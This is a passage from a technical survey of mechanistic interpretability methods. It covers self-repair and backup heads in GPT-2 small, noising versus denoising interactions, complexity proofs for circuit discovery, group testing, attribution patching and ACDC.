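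Researchers who study causation call this pattern preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, but Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to have made no difference. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to GPT-2 small in *Slaying the Hydra*. When they noised each group separately, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. When they also held various later components at their normal values, so that those components couldn't compensate, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

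### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They ablated the attention heads one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. In one example, ablating the heads in layer 18 increased the contribution of the heads in layer 20. Late neuron blocks, which often lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

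This kind of compensation is known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is what the head directly adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, so it isn't limited to narrow tasks. On average it made up for only part of the head's effect, and the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, and the model did better without the head.

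Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges the remaining contributions. Suppose the head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit of 10. Ablation alone would leave 9.5, but if the rest grows by 2%, the logit is 9.69, so rescaling recovers 0.19 of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

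The negative name movers also help compensate for ablating the name movers. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they suppress the name in response to the name movers' output, and suppress it less once a researcher has ablated those heads. This raises the correct name's logit without any head taking over the copying.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works more like this than like a backup switching on. An ordinary ablation can't settle the question, because it compares only two states. They therefore varied the strength of a signal in steps. Their four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons from their normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to the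 value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict, and found that a straight line described it well:

contribution = k + γλ

If γ is negative, they call the component a counterweight. For example, with k = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, it contributes −0.3 normally and +0.2 when the signal is gone. A researcher who saw only these two numbers might think the component had switched on, although the same rule produces both.

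Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those cases, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the main experiments used one task and only directions that write words related to truth or falsity. Whether the response is gradual or sudden, the component's contribution depends on the state of another component, so the effects of ablating each one separately don't sum to the effect of ablating both.

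### What noising and denoising measure

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) shows that an interaction term is present even when a researcher patches a single component. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around every component, and the other heads in a layer also carry information around any one head. Noising changes the component while everything around it stays on the original prompt, whereas denoising restores the component while everything around it stays on the changed prompt. If later layers combine the component's output with the surrounding information nonlinearly, noising and denoising give different results.

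Write Y(o, c) for the score when the rest of the network runs on the original prompt (o) and the component's value comes from the changed one (c). There are four such scores, and they define three quantities:

- Natural indirect effect, which noising measures: NIE = Y(o, o) − Y(o, c)
- Pure indirect effect, which denoising measures: PIE = Y(c, o) − Y(c, c)
- Interaction: INT = Y(o, o) − Y(o, c) − Y(c, o) + Y(c, c)

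So NIE = PIE + INT. The pure effect is "pure" because only the component carries information from the original prompt. These names vary across the literature. Judea Pearl, who defined the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for what we call the pure effect here.

As an example, suppose the component writes m, everything around it supplies b, and later layers multiply the two.

| | Component original, m = 3 | Component changed, m = 1 |
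|---|---|---|
| Rest original, b = 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Rest changed, b = 2 | 6 | 2 |

Noising the component gives an effect of 15 − 5 = 10 and denoising it gives 6 − 2 = 4, so the interaction is 10 − 4 = 6. More than half of the effect measured by noising therefore depends on the rest of the network.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The changed prompts used three unrelated names, so they contained neither a repeated name nor the two names in the score. The table gives each head's effect and its rank among the 144 heads.

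| Head | Class | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1st) | 0.29 (12th) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2nd) | −0.47 (142nd) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4th) | 0.11 (20th) | −0.37 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19th) | 1.08 (2nd) | +1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133rd) | 1.21 (1st) | +1.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144th) | −1.25 (144th) | +0.37 |

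Restoring head 9.9 in the changed run has a large effect because no other part supplies "Mary" there. Removing it from the normal run has little effect because the rest of the network makes up for most of the loss. Head 9.6 is one of the three main name movers, yet noising makes it look like one of the most harmful heads in the network.

Heads 5.5 and 8.6 show the opposite pattern. They help the name movers avoid "John", but the changed run has no "Mary" or "John" to choose between, so restoring their signal has no effect. Ranking heads by denoising would miss most of the early part of the circuit, and ranking them by noising would underrate the heads at its end.

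### What makes the interaction large

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it. K is the largest curvature, measured by second derivatives, of the later computation between the four states. In the multiplication example, the component changes by 2, the rest changes by 3, and K is 1, so the limit is 6, which equals the interaction. If later layers added m and b instead of multiplying them, K and the interaction would both be zero, however large the changes were.

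The distance terms suggest that the two measures agree more closely when the prompts are similar. The researchers tested this by ranking the heads by each measure and computing the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the greater-than task below, the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and the changed prompt has "01" in place of "32".

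| Task | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

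The correlation between the noising and denoising rankings is only 0.15, so one ranking is a poor guide to the other. Using similar prompts avoids this disagreement but limits what the test can find. With swapped names, both prompts contain a repeated name, and noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26. With three unrelated names, noising ranks one of these heads second.

Interactions are also much rarer in networks built by Tracr, a compiler that turns short written programs into working transformers. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on these networks because the right answer is known. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a nonlinear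 step seldom depends on both a component and its surroundings. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on these benchmarks but fail on a trained network.

### From single components to sets

When a researcher patches two components together, a further term appears:

joint effect of A and B = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

This cross-interaction, xINT, is the change in one component's effect once the other is patched. Its sign is the opposite of INT's. In an OR arrangement, INT is −1 because A matters less while B works, and xINT is +1 because A matters more once B is gone. In an AND arrangement, INT is +1 and xINT is −1.

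In the greater-than task, ablating neuron block 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating neuron block 2 lowers it by 0.517, for a total of 0.891. Ablating both together lowers it by 1.107. The difference, 0.216, is the cross-interaction, and it arises because the two blocks are partly redundant.

For a larger set, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset with two or more members. Three components therefore have three pair terms and one triple term. The three neurons in the previous section have an effect only when all three are ablated together. Their single effects and pair terms are all zero, so the triple term equals the whole effect. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million cross-interactions.

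These terms can be so large that ablating more heads does less damage. On the IOI prompts, ablating all 144 heads lowered the score by 3.68 on average, while ablating only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75. The smaller ablation did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. When every head is ablated, no information about Mary or John can reach the last position, so the network has no basis for preferring either name. When only the circuit is ablated, the other heads still pass on information, and the network favours the wrong name. Ablating those other heads lowers the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

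Wang and colleagues had seen signs of such effects when they removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole network and compared the two scores. The scores stayed close when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they chose heads one by one to maximize the gap between the scores, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the normal score. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, so testing one class at a time would have missed them.

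### Within one layer and across layers

Heads in the same layer all read the same residual stream, so ablating one can't change what the others write. The same is true of neurons in one block. Their outputs add up in the stream and interact only when a later nonlinear step acts on their sum. For example, a later neuron might respond as strongly to either of two heads alone as to both together.

A component can also change what another component in a later layer writes. This happens when later heads self-repair, and in chains where one component supplies another's input. Ablation effects in a chain are not additive, even if every step is linear. Suppose A writes 1, B copies it, and the score is whatever B writes. Ablating A, B or both lowers the score by 1, although the two single effects add up to 2. The IOI circuit contains chains like this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each S-inhibition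 head with each of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, and all 36 pairs had a negative cross-interaction. The strongest, −0.50, was between heads 5.5 and 8.6.

The order of the layers also limits which heads can act as backups. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are on the list of eight, but they are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so ablating the name movers can't change the output of these two heads. Their effect on the score changes by less than 0.03.

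Ablating heads or neurons within a single layer rules out chains between them, but their effects still may not add up, because later layers can respond to the loss. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even when ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only the final rescaling comes afterward.

### When a single score can be trusted

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. Each component needs one noising run and one denoising run, and all components share two unpatched runs, one on each prompt. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small therefore need 290 runs per pair of prompts. If INT is close to zero, the component has about the same effect whether the rest of the network runs on the original prompt or the changed one, so a single score describes its effect on those prompts fairly well. A large INT shows that the score depends on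 which of the two prompts the rest of the network runs on.

The sign and size of the pure effect and the interaction also give clues about a component's role. Most name movers and similar backups have a positive pure effect and a negative interaction. Heads that supply signals to other heads have a pure effect near zero and a positive interaction. The negative name movers have a negative pure effect and a positive interaction.

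But INT doesn't identify the other components involved. Four of the eight backups look like stand-ins for the name movers, because they resemble them and have a negative INT, but the effects of three of those four barely change when the name movers are ablated. Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. The two largest changes come from heads that harm the answer in the intact network. The effect of head 11.2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24, and that of the negative name mover 10.7 goes from −1.25 to +0.27. Detecting these dependencies required ablating the name movers as a group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore see INT as a way to guide the search over combinations, but not to replace it.

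## What has been proved about the difficulty of the search

A search can be easy even when the number of combinations is huge. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, gives the example of finding the shortest route on a road map. The number of possible routes can grow exponentially with the number of places, but a standard algorithm finds the shortest one in a number of steps that grows only as the square of the number of places. For several versions of the search for the neurons behind a behaviour, however, researchers have proved that no similar shortcut works on every network unless a widely held conjecture is false.

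### Easy to check, hard to solve

Computer scientists judge a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size, n. They call a problem tractable if the growth is polynomial, such as n² or n³. For the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small, n² is about 9.4 million, while 2ⁿ is about 10^925. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm always solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one.

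Suppose an organisation wants to invite k people so that every committee has at least one member present. Deciding whether a suitable list of k people exists is the hitting set problem. Checking a given list is quick, so the problem is in NP, but nobody has found an algorithm that always solves it in polynomial time.

Computer scientists compare problems by reduction, a fast procedure that turns any case of problem A into a case of problem B with the same answer. If B had a fast algorithm, A would have one too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Hitting set is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would solve every problem in NP and prove that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it.

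### Six questions about a nervous system

Ramaswamy imagines an experimenter studying one animal that performs one behaviour, such as responding to an odour. The experimenter knows the complete wiring, can record every neuron, can silence or stimulate any set of neurons, and can choose each experiment based on earlier results. Neuroscientists are far from having this control, but researchers who study artificial networks already have it.

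Ramaswamy defines several kinds of neuron sets:

- A degenerate circuit is a set that still produces the behaviour when all other neurons are silent. In other words, it is sufficient.
- A minimal degenerate circuit contains no smaller degenerate circuit.
- A minimum degenerate circuit is the smallest one in the network.
- A vital set shares at least one neuron with every degenerate circuit, so silencing it always stops the behaviour. It is minimal if it contains no smaller vital set.

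For example, a network might have eight neurons, A to H. The behaviour occurs if A and B are both active, or if C, D and E are all active. F, G and H have no effect on it. The table gives Ramaswamy's six questions and their answers for this network.

| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Find a degenerate circuit of size k | For k = 3: A, B and C |
| Find a minimal degenerate circuit of size k | For k = 3: C, D and E |
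| Find a minimum degenerate circuit | A and B |
| Find every neuron that is vital on its own | There are none |
| Count the minimal vital sets of size k | For k = 2: six |
| Find a minimal vital set of size k | For k = 2: A and C |

With eight neurons, an experimenter could test all 256 subsets. Ramaswamy proves that, unless P = NP, no method can answer even one of these questions efficiently for every network. The paper describes the number of experiments needed as exponential, but the proofs rule out only polynomial numbers. Ruling out growth rates in between, such as 2^√n for n neurons, would require a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The distinction makes little practical difference, because with 3,072 neurons even 2^√n experiments would take about 1.5 million years at 1,000 a second.

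Ramaswamy argues that a short series of experiments would give a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, because a computer can simulate each experiment in polynomial time. This follows only if planning the experiments is also fast. Someone who knew a network's weights could replace every experiment with calculation, so the proofs limit the total work of planning and testing rather than the number of tests alone.

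Silencing each neuron in turn to see which losses stop the behaviour would answer the fourth question if silencing more neurons never restored the behaviour. But in the networks that Ramaswamy constructs for this question, silencing one neuron can stop the behaviour, and silencing all but the right few can restore it. GPT-2 small shows a milder effect of the same kind, since ablating all 144 heads damages the IOI score less than ablating only the 26 in the circuit.

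### A hard search inside one layer

Ramaswamy proves the first five questions hard by reduction from clique, the problem of finding k people in a group who all know each other. The sixth proof uses the hitting set problem and is the most relevant to interventions on a single layer, because the neurons to be found are all in the same layer.

Suppose that Ada and Ben form one committee, Ben and Cleo another, and Cleo and Dan a third. The question is whether two guests can represent all three. To turn this into a question about neurons, build the following network:

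1. A sensory neuron activates a first layer with one neuron per person.
2. A second layer has three neurons for each committee. Each of them fires only if the neurons of all the committee's members fire.
3. A motor neuron produces the behaviour if at least one neuron in the second layer fires.

Silencing Ben's neuron switches off the first two committees, but the third still triggers the behaviour. An experimenter has to silence at least one member of every committee to stop the behaviour through the first layer. Silencing Ben and Cleo does this, and those two are also a valid guest list. Silencing Ada and Dan fails because the committee of Ben and Cleo is still active.

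Each committee has three copies, so switching off even one committee in the second layer would take three neurons, which rules out a smaller solution there. In general, k guests require k + 1 copies of each committee. The sensory and motor neurons can't be part of a minimal vital set of two, because each is vital on its own. The network therefore has a minimal vital set of size k exactly when the committees have a minimal guest list of size k. A fast way to find such sets in any network would also be a fast way to solve hitting set.

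Ablating any one neuron in the first layer of this network has no effect on the behaviour, so testing the neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matter.

### Results for artificial networks

Ramaswamy raised the possibility that deep networks pose a similar barrier. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved results of this kind for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made of successive layers of neurons. The neuron blocks of a transformer have the same form, so the results bear on searches for individual neurons in transformers.

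In their paper, a circuit is a set of neurons. Most of their questions have a local version, about given inputs, and a global version, about every possible input.

| Question | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Complete for a class above NP |
| Can ablating at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
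| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive every ablation of up to k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

In the top row, the global question is harder because even checking a proposed circuit may require considering every possible input, and a network that takes 100 binary values has about 10^30 possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap in difficulty partly explains why some circuits match a network on a test set but not on other inputs.

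The question about surviving every ablation came up earlier, with the failure of three neurons. The prefix "co" means that a "no" answer is easy to check, because one run of the right ablation proves it, but there is no known short proof for every "yes". #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

### Keeping some quantities small

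Hardness in general would matter less if the difficulty came from a quantity that is small in practice, such as the number of neurons sought, k. Trying all sets of k neurons out of n takes roughly n^k runs. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k, so testing all sets of five neurons in a layer of 3,072 would take 72,000 years at 1,000 runs a second. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in f(k) × n^c steps, where c doesn't depend on k. If the search took 2^k × n runs, for instance, finding ten neurons in the same layer would take about 3.1 million runs, or less than an hour.

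Under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists for bounded sufficient circuits, even if the circuit's size, the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and its largest weight and bias are all small. Ablation and patching also stay hard when both the depth and the number of neurons ablated or patched are small. Making a network shallower therefore doesn't remove the difficulty. None of these results requires the network's layers to be narrow. If depth and width were both small, the whole network would be small enough to search exhaustively, but the layers of current models are getting wider.

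Checking whether a behaviour survives every ablation is tractable when the chosen group of neurons is small. A researcher can then test every subset of the group on one input, however large the network is, but must first know which neurons to include.

### Accepting an approximate answer

Some kinds of approximation are also hard. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, and no family of such algorithms can come within every chosen percentage of it, even if smaller percentages are allowed more time. They also ruled out three kinds of polynomial-time probabilistic algorithm, which may sometimes be wrong or slow. The same results hold for finding the smallest set of neurons to ablate or patch. These results don't rule out weaker guarantees, such as always staying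 within three times the minimum.

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves a stronger result for a related problem: finding a small set of input values that, when held fixed, preserves a network's decision with at least a given probability while the other inputs are random. One example in the paper is a function that returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 0. On the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees that output, while fixing only x₁ gives it with a probability of 75%. One fixed input is therefore enough if the required probability is 70%, but 90% requires two.

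Sampling makes it easy to check a proposed set unless its true probability is extremely close to the threshold, but choosing a small set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any positive α, where d is the number of inputs. With α = 1/2, this rules out a guarantee of staying within √d times the minimum size, which is 100 times for 10,000 inputs.

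### With one hidden layer

Adolfi and colleagues also prove hardness for networks with only one hidden layer, but that result is about finding sets of input values that determine the output, not sets of hidden neurons. Their reduction for sufficient circuits uses two hidden layers, as does the committee network. When a network has only one hidden layer, whether it is hard to search within that layer depends on what the explanation has to cover.

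The search is easy with one prompt and two possible answers. Each hidden neuron adds a fixed amount to a score, and the network answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose the contributions are 4, 3, 1 and −2, so the total is 6. To change the answer with as few ablations as possible, a researcher ablates the largest contributions first. Removing the 4 leaves 2, and removing the 3 as well leaves −1, which changes the answer. No single ablation would have been enough. The same method works for thousands of neurons because their effects add up, so the researcher only has to sort them.

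With many prompts, the search can be hard even in one layer. Let each hidden neuron stand for a person again, and let each prompt stand for a committee and activate its members' neurons. The network answers "yes" if at least one neuron is active. A set of neurons that preserves the answer on every prompt must include a member of every committee, so finding the smallest such set is the hitting set problem. The same problem arises with a single prompt if the right answer has to outscore many rivals and different neurons lower the scores of different rivals.

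When a researcher compares two names on one prompt in GPT-2 small, the last neuron block is close to the easy case, because only the final rescaling and a matrix come after it. Every earlier block feeds into more nonlinear layers, which could in principle contain an arrangement like the committee network.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

Quasi-minimality is a useful relaxation that is easy to satisfy. A quasi-minimal circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. Its other neurons may or may not be needed. Ramaswamy finds such a circuit by binary search, which works as follows on the network with neurons A to H.

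1. Choose an order for silencing the neurons, here alphabetical. This gives nine sets, from all eight neurons down to none. The full set works and the empty set fails.
2. Test the middle set, which is E, F, G and H. It fails, so somewhere between eight neurons and these four the behaviour stops.
3. Test the set halfway between, from C to H. It works, because C, D and E are active.
4. Test the set from D to H. It fails, so the search ends.

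The circuit is C, D, E, F, G and H, and C is its breaking point. The search took three tests. It takes 12 tests for a layer of 3,072 neurons and would take about 37 for a brain with 100 billion neurons.

The search kept F, G and H, which do nothing, and missed the smaller circuit of A and B. C is a breaking point only when the circuit runs in isolation. In the intact network, silencing C has no effect, because A and B still produce the behaviour. Searching in a different order would also have found a different circuit, so Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights and gradients to guide the search towards smaller circuits.

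If silencing more neurons never restores the behaviour, repeating the search removes the unnecessary neurons. The researcher keeps C and searches among the remaining five, which shows that D must stay. Searching again with both C and D kept shows the same for E. C, D and E work without the others, so they form a minimal circuit. However, the procedure finds the smallest circuit, A and B, only if it happens to start with a suitable order. If further silencing can restore the behaviour, the final circuit may not even be minimal.

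Adolfi and colleagues prove that a similar relaxation makes patching tractable. The relaxed task is to find a set of neurons whose patched values produce the desired output on all the chosen inputs, and to identify one neuron in the set without which the patch fails on at least one of those inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular search method, which goes through the components one at a time and removes each one if doing so barely changes the behaviour, gives interesting results because it suits the search for quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts.

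### Worst cases and trained networks

An NP-hardness proof shows that every fast method fails on some networks, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 is one of them. The committee network is hard to search because it was built, rather than trained, to encode a hard problem. A network trained to predict text might never develop anything like it.

Ramaswamy acknowledges this but points out that the hard networks look rather simple, and expects networks that do more complex things to be at least as hard. This argument is weak because a complex network can have regularities that make it easy to search, as road maps do. Ramaswamy's reply on modularity is stronger. Some neuroscientists had hoped that a brain divided into modules would need far fewer experiments, but the network built in the reduction for the fifth question is made of separate modules, and the question is still hard. But each of those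 modules is hard to analyse by itself, so small or simple modules could still help.

Another part of the case applies only to animals. Most species Ramaswamy considers have more neurons than there are seconds in an average life, so there isn't time for even one experiment per neuron. In an artificial network, testing every neuron in a layer separately takes seconds.

Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis on the grounds that researchers know little about which networks they will encounter, and that this analysis shows which problems they can solve without further assumptions. They also argue that experimental results agree with their proofs, since existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful, too large or different from one run to the next. But those failures could have other causes. Wu and colleagues traced part of the variation between circuits to imprecise importance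 scores and part to real differences between prompts, and neither cause requires the search to be computationally hard.

Training might also produce structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, though they think the evidence so far is against it. One candidate is redundancy, where many circuits support the same behaviour. A search is then more likely to find one of them, but the researcher has to choose between several competing explanations.

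Solvers can also often handle NP-complete problems in practice. For example, satisfiability solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true, perform reasonably well on many cases that arise in practice. Because the local versions of sufficient circuits, ablation and patching are NP-complete, a researcher can efficiently translate them into such formulas. The global version of sufficient circuits has no efficient translation unless the classes above NP collapse. Adolfi and colleagues don't try a solver on a trained network, so their paper doesn't show how large a network this approach could handle.

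The proofs also require a circuit to reproduce a yes-or-no output exactly, whereas researchers running experiments usually accept one that recovers, say, 90% of a score. Adolfi and colleagues suggest allowing some error in the output in future work, and note that continuous outputs don't necessarily make the problems easier. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their paper, is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

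A proof that the search is usually easy or usually hard in trained networks would have to start from properties those networks share. Adolfi and colleagues propose that experimenters look for quantities that stay small in real models, and that theorists then check whether small values make the search tractable. One candidate is the size of the group in which backups can occur.

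## Methods that search part of the space

The hardness results don't rule out methods that work well on some networks and fail on others. Each method in use relies on some regularity, for instance that few components matter or that their effects roughly add up, and can miss whatever breaks it. A calculation from outside interpretability shows how much such a regularity can reduce the search.

### How few tests could be enough

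Suppose exactly ten of the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small matter for a behaviour, and ablating a set of neurons changes the behaviour whenever the set contains at least one of them. There are about 2 × 10^28 possible sets of ten. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of sets still in question, so the number of tests must be at least

log₂(3,072 choose 10) ≈ 94.04

That means 95 tests in the worst case, and a simple procedure comes close:

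1. Ablate half of the neurons. If the behaviour changes, search that half. If not, search the other half.
2. Keep halving the group in the same way until one neuron is left. This takes at most 12 tests, because 2^12 is more than 3,072.
3. Set that neuron aside and start again with the rest.

Ten rounds take at most 120 tests, compared with 3,072 for testing every neuron separately. Statisticians call this group testing, and it goes back to the pooling of soldiers' blood samples in the Second World War.

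The procedure fails when neurons interact. If two neurons back each other up, ablating a half that contains only one of them changes nothing, and the search continues in the wrong place. The three-neuron failure described earlier would appear in the first test only if the ablated half contained all three neurons, which happens about one time in eight. Neurons with opposite effects can also cancel each other out. Numbers near 94 are therefore achievable only if few neurons matter and their effects are nearly additive.

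A behaviour score gives more information than a yes-or-no result. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use this in a method called subsampling. Each run patches a random set of components, including each one with probability p. A component's estimated effect is the average change in score across runs that patched it minus the average change across runs that didn't, so every run contributes to every estimate. If the components don't interact, the estimates are correct on average.

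When neurons interact, subsampling gives biased estimates of their individual effects, but the bias can help find neurons that matter only in combination. Suppose three neurons have an effect only when all three are patched, and each neuron is included in the patched set independently with probability p. Subsampling would give each of the three an estimate of p² times the full effect, because p² is the chance that the other two are also in the set. That is a quarter of the full effect for p = 0.5 and a ten-thousandth for p = 0.01. However, a large p adds noise because many other neurons are patched too.

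Kramár and colleagues compared subsampling and other pooled tests with a gradient estimate in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The gradient estimate found the most important components using less compute.

### Scoring every component with one gradient

The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and exact patching needs a forward pass for each. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effects of all these patches at once.

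Write L(a) for the behaviour score as a function of one component's activation, with the rest of the network computing as usual. The activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the changed one. The exact effect of the patch is L(a′) − L(a). Treating L as a straight line near a gives a first-order approximation:

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives a and a′. One backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, gives the gradient for every activation in the network. These three passes are enough to score all 2.7 billion combinations.

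The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so the estimate fails when L is flat at a but not further away. This often happens with attention weights. If only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid function of the match between query and key. If the match is 5 on the original prompt and −5 on the changed one, the weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007. The slope at 5 is only 0.0066, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.066, which is about 15 times too small.

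| Method | Estimated change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Exact patch | −0.987 |
| Attribution patching | −0.066 |
| Attribution patching with a second-order term | −0.394 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −0.980 |

Kramár and colleagues found many missed queries and keys of this kind. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows. In the example, this gives the exact change in the weight. Doing it for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

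Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at a with the average gradient at m points between a′ and a, so it needs m forward and backward passes instead of one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a compromise that takes less compute. It scores all heads by attribution patching, uses a reliability score to flag doubtful estimates, and computes a second-order correction only for the flagged heads. As the table shows, a correction based on the curvature at a single point can still be far off when the component is deeply saturated.

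Estimates can also fail when effects cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −0.90, the direct effect is no longer canceled. Kramár and colleagues found this more useful for single pairs of prompts than for averages over many, because cancellation depends on the prompt.

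None of these methods fully accounts for interactions. In the backup formula from earlier, y = a + (1 − a)b with both values at 1, the gradient is zero for a and for b, so attribution patching misses both. Integrated gradients does better if it moves the whole input gradually from the changed prompt to the original, because a and b then rise together from 0 to 1. Each receives a score of 0.5, which shows that they share the effect but not how they combine. They would receive the same scores if the output were ab, where both are necessary, or (a + b)/2, where their effects add.

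*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also cites a proof that attribution methods with two properties of integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to nearby counterfactual inputs.

These weaknesses matter less if the researcher uses gradients to rank components and then actually patches the highest-ranked ones. Patching exposes false positives, but this method still misses components that the gradients ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues estimate how large a missed effect could be by patching random subsets of the remaining components. This estimate again assumes that effects roughly add up.

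### Adding or removing parts one at a time

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the network as a graph whose connections run from each head or neuron block to the later ones that read its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections if we count the query, key and value inputs of each head separately. ACDC starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output:

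1. Replace what one connection carries with its value on the changed prompt.
2. Measure how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the full network, using KL divergence.
3. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection out. Otherwise restore it.

This takes one forward pass per connection for each prompt. At 1,000 passes a second, 100 prompts would take 54 minutes in GPT-2 small. Doubling the number of heads roughly quadruples the number of connections, so the running time rises quickly in larger models.

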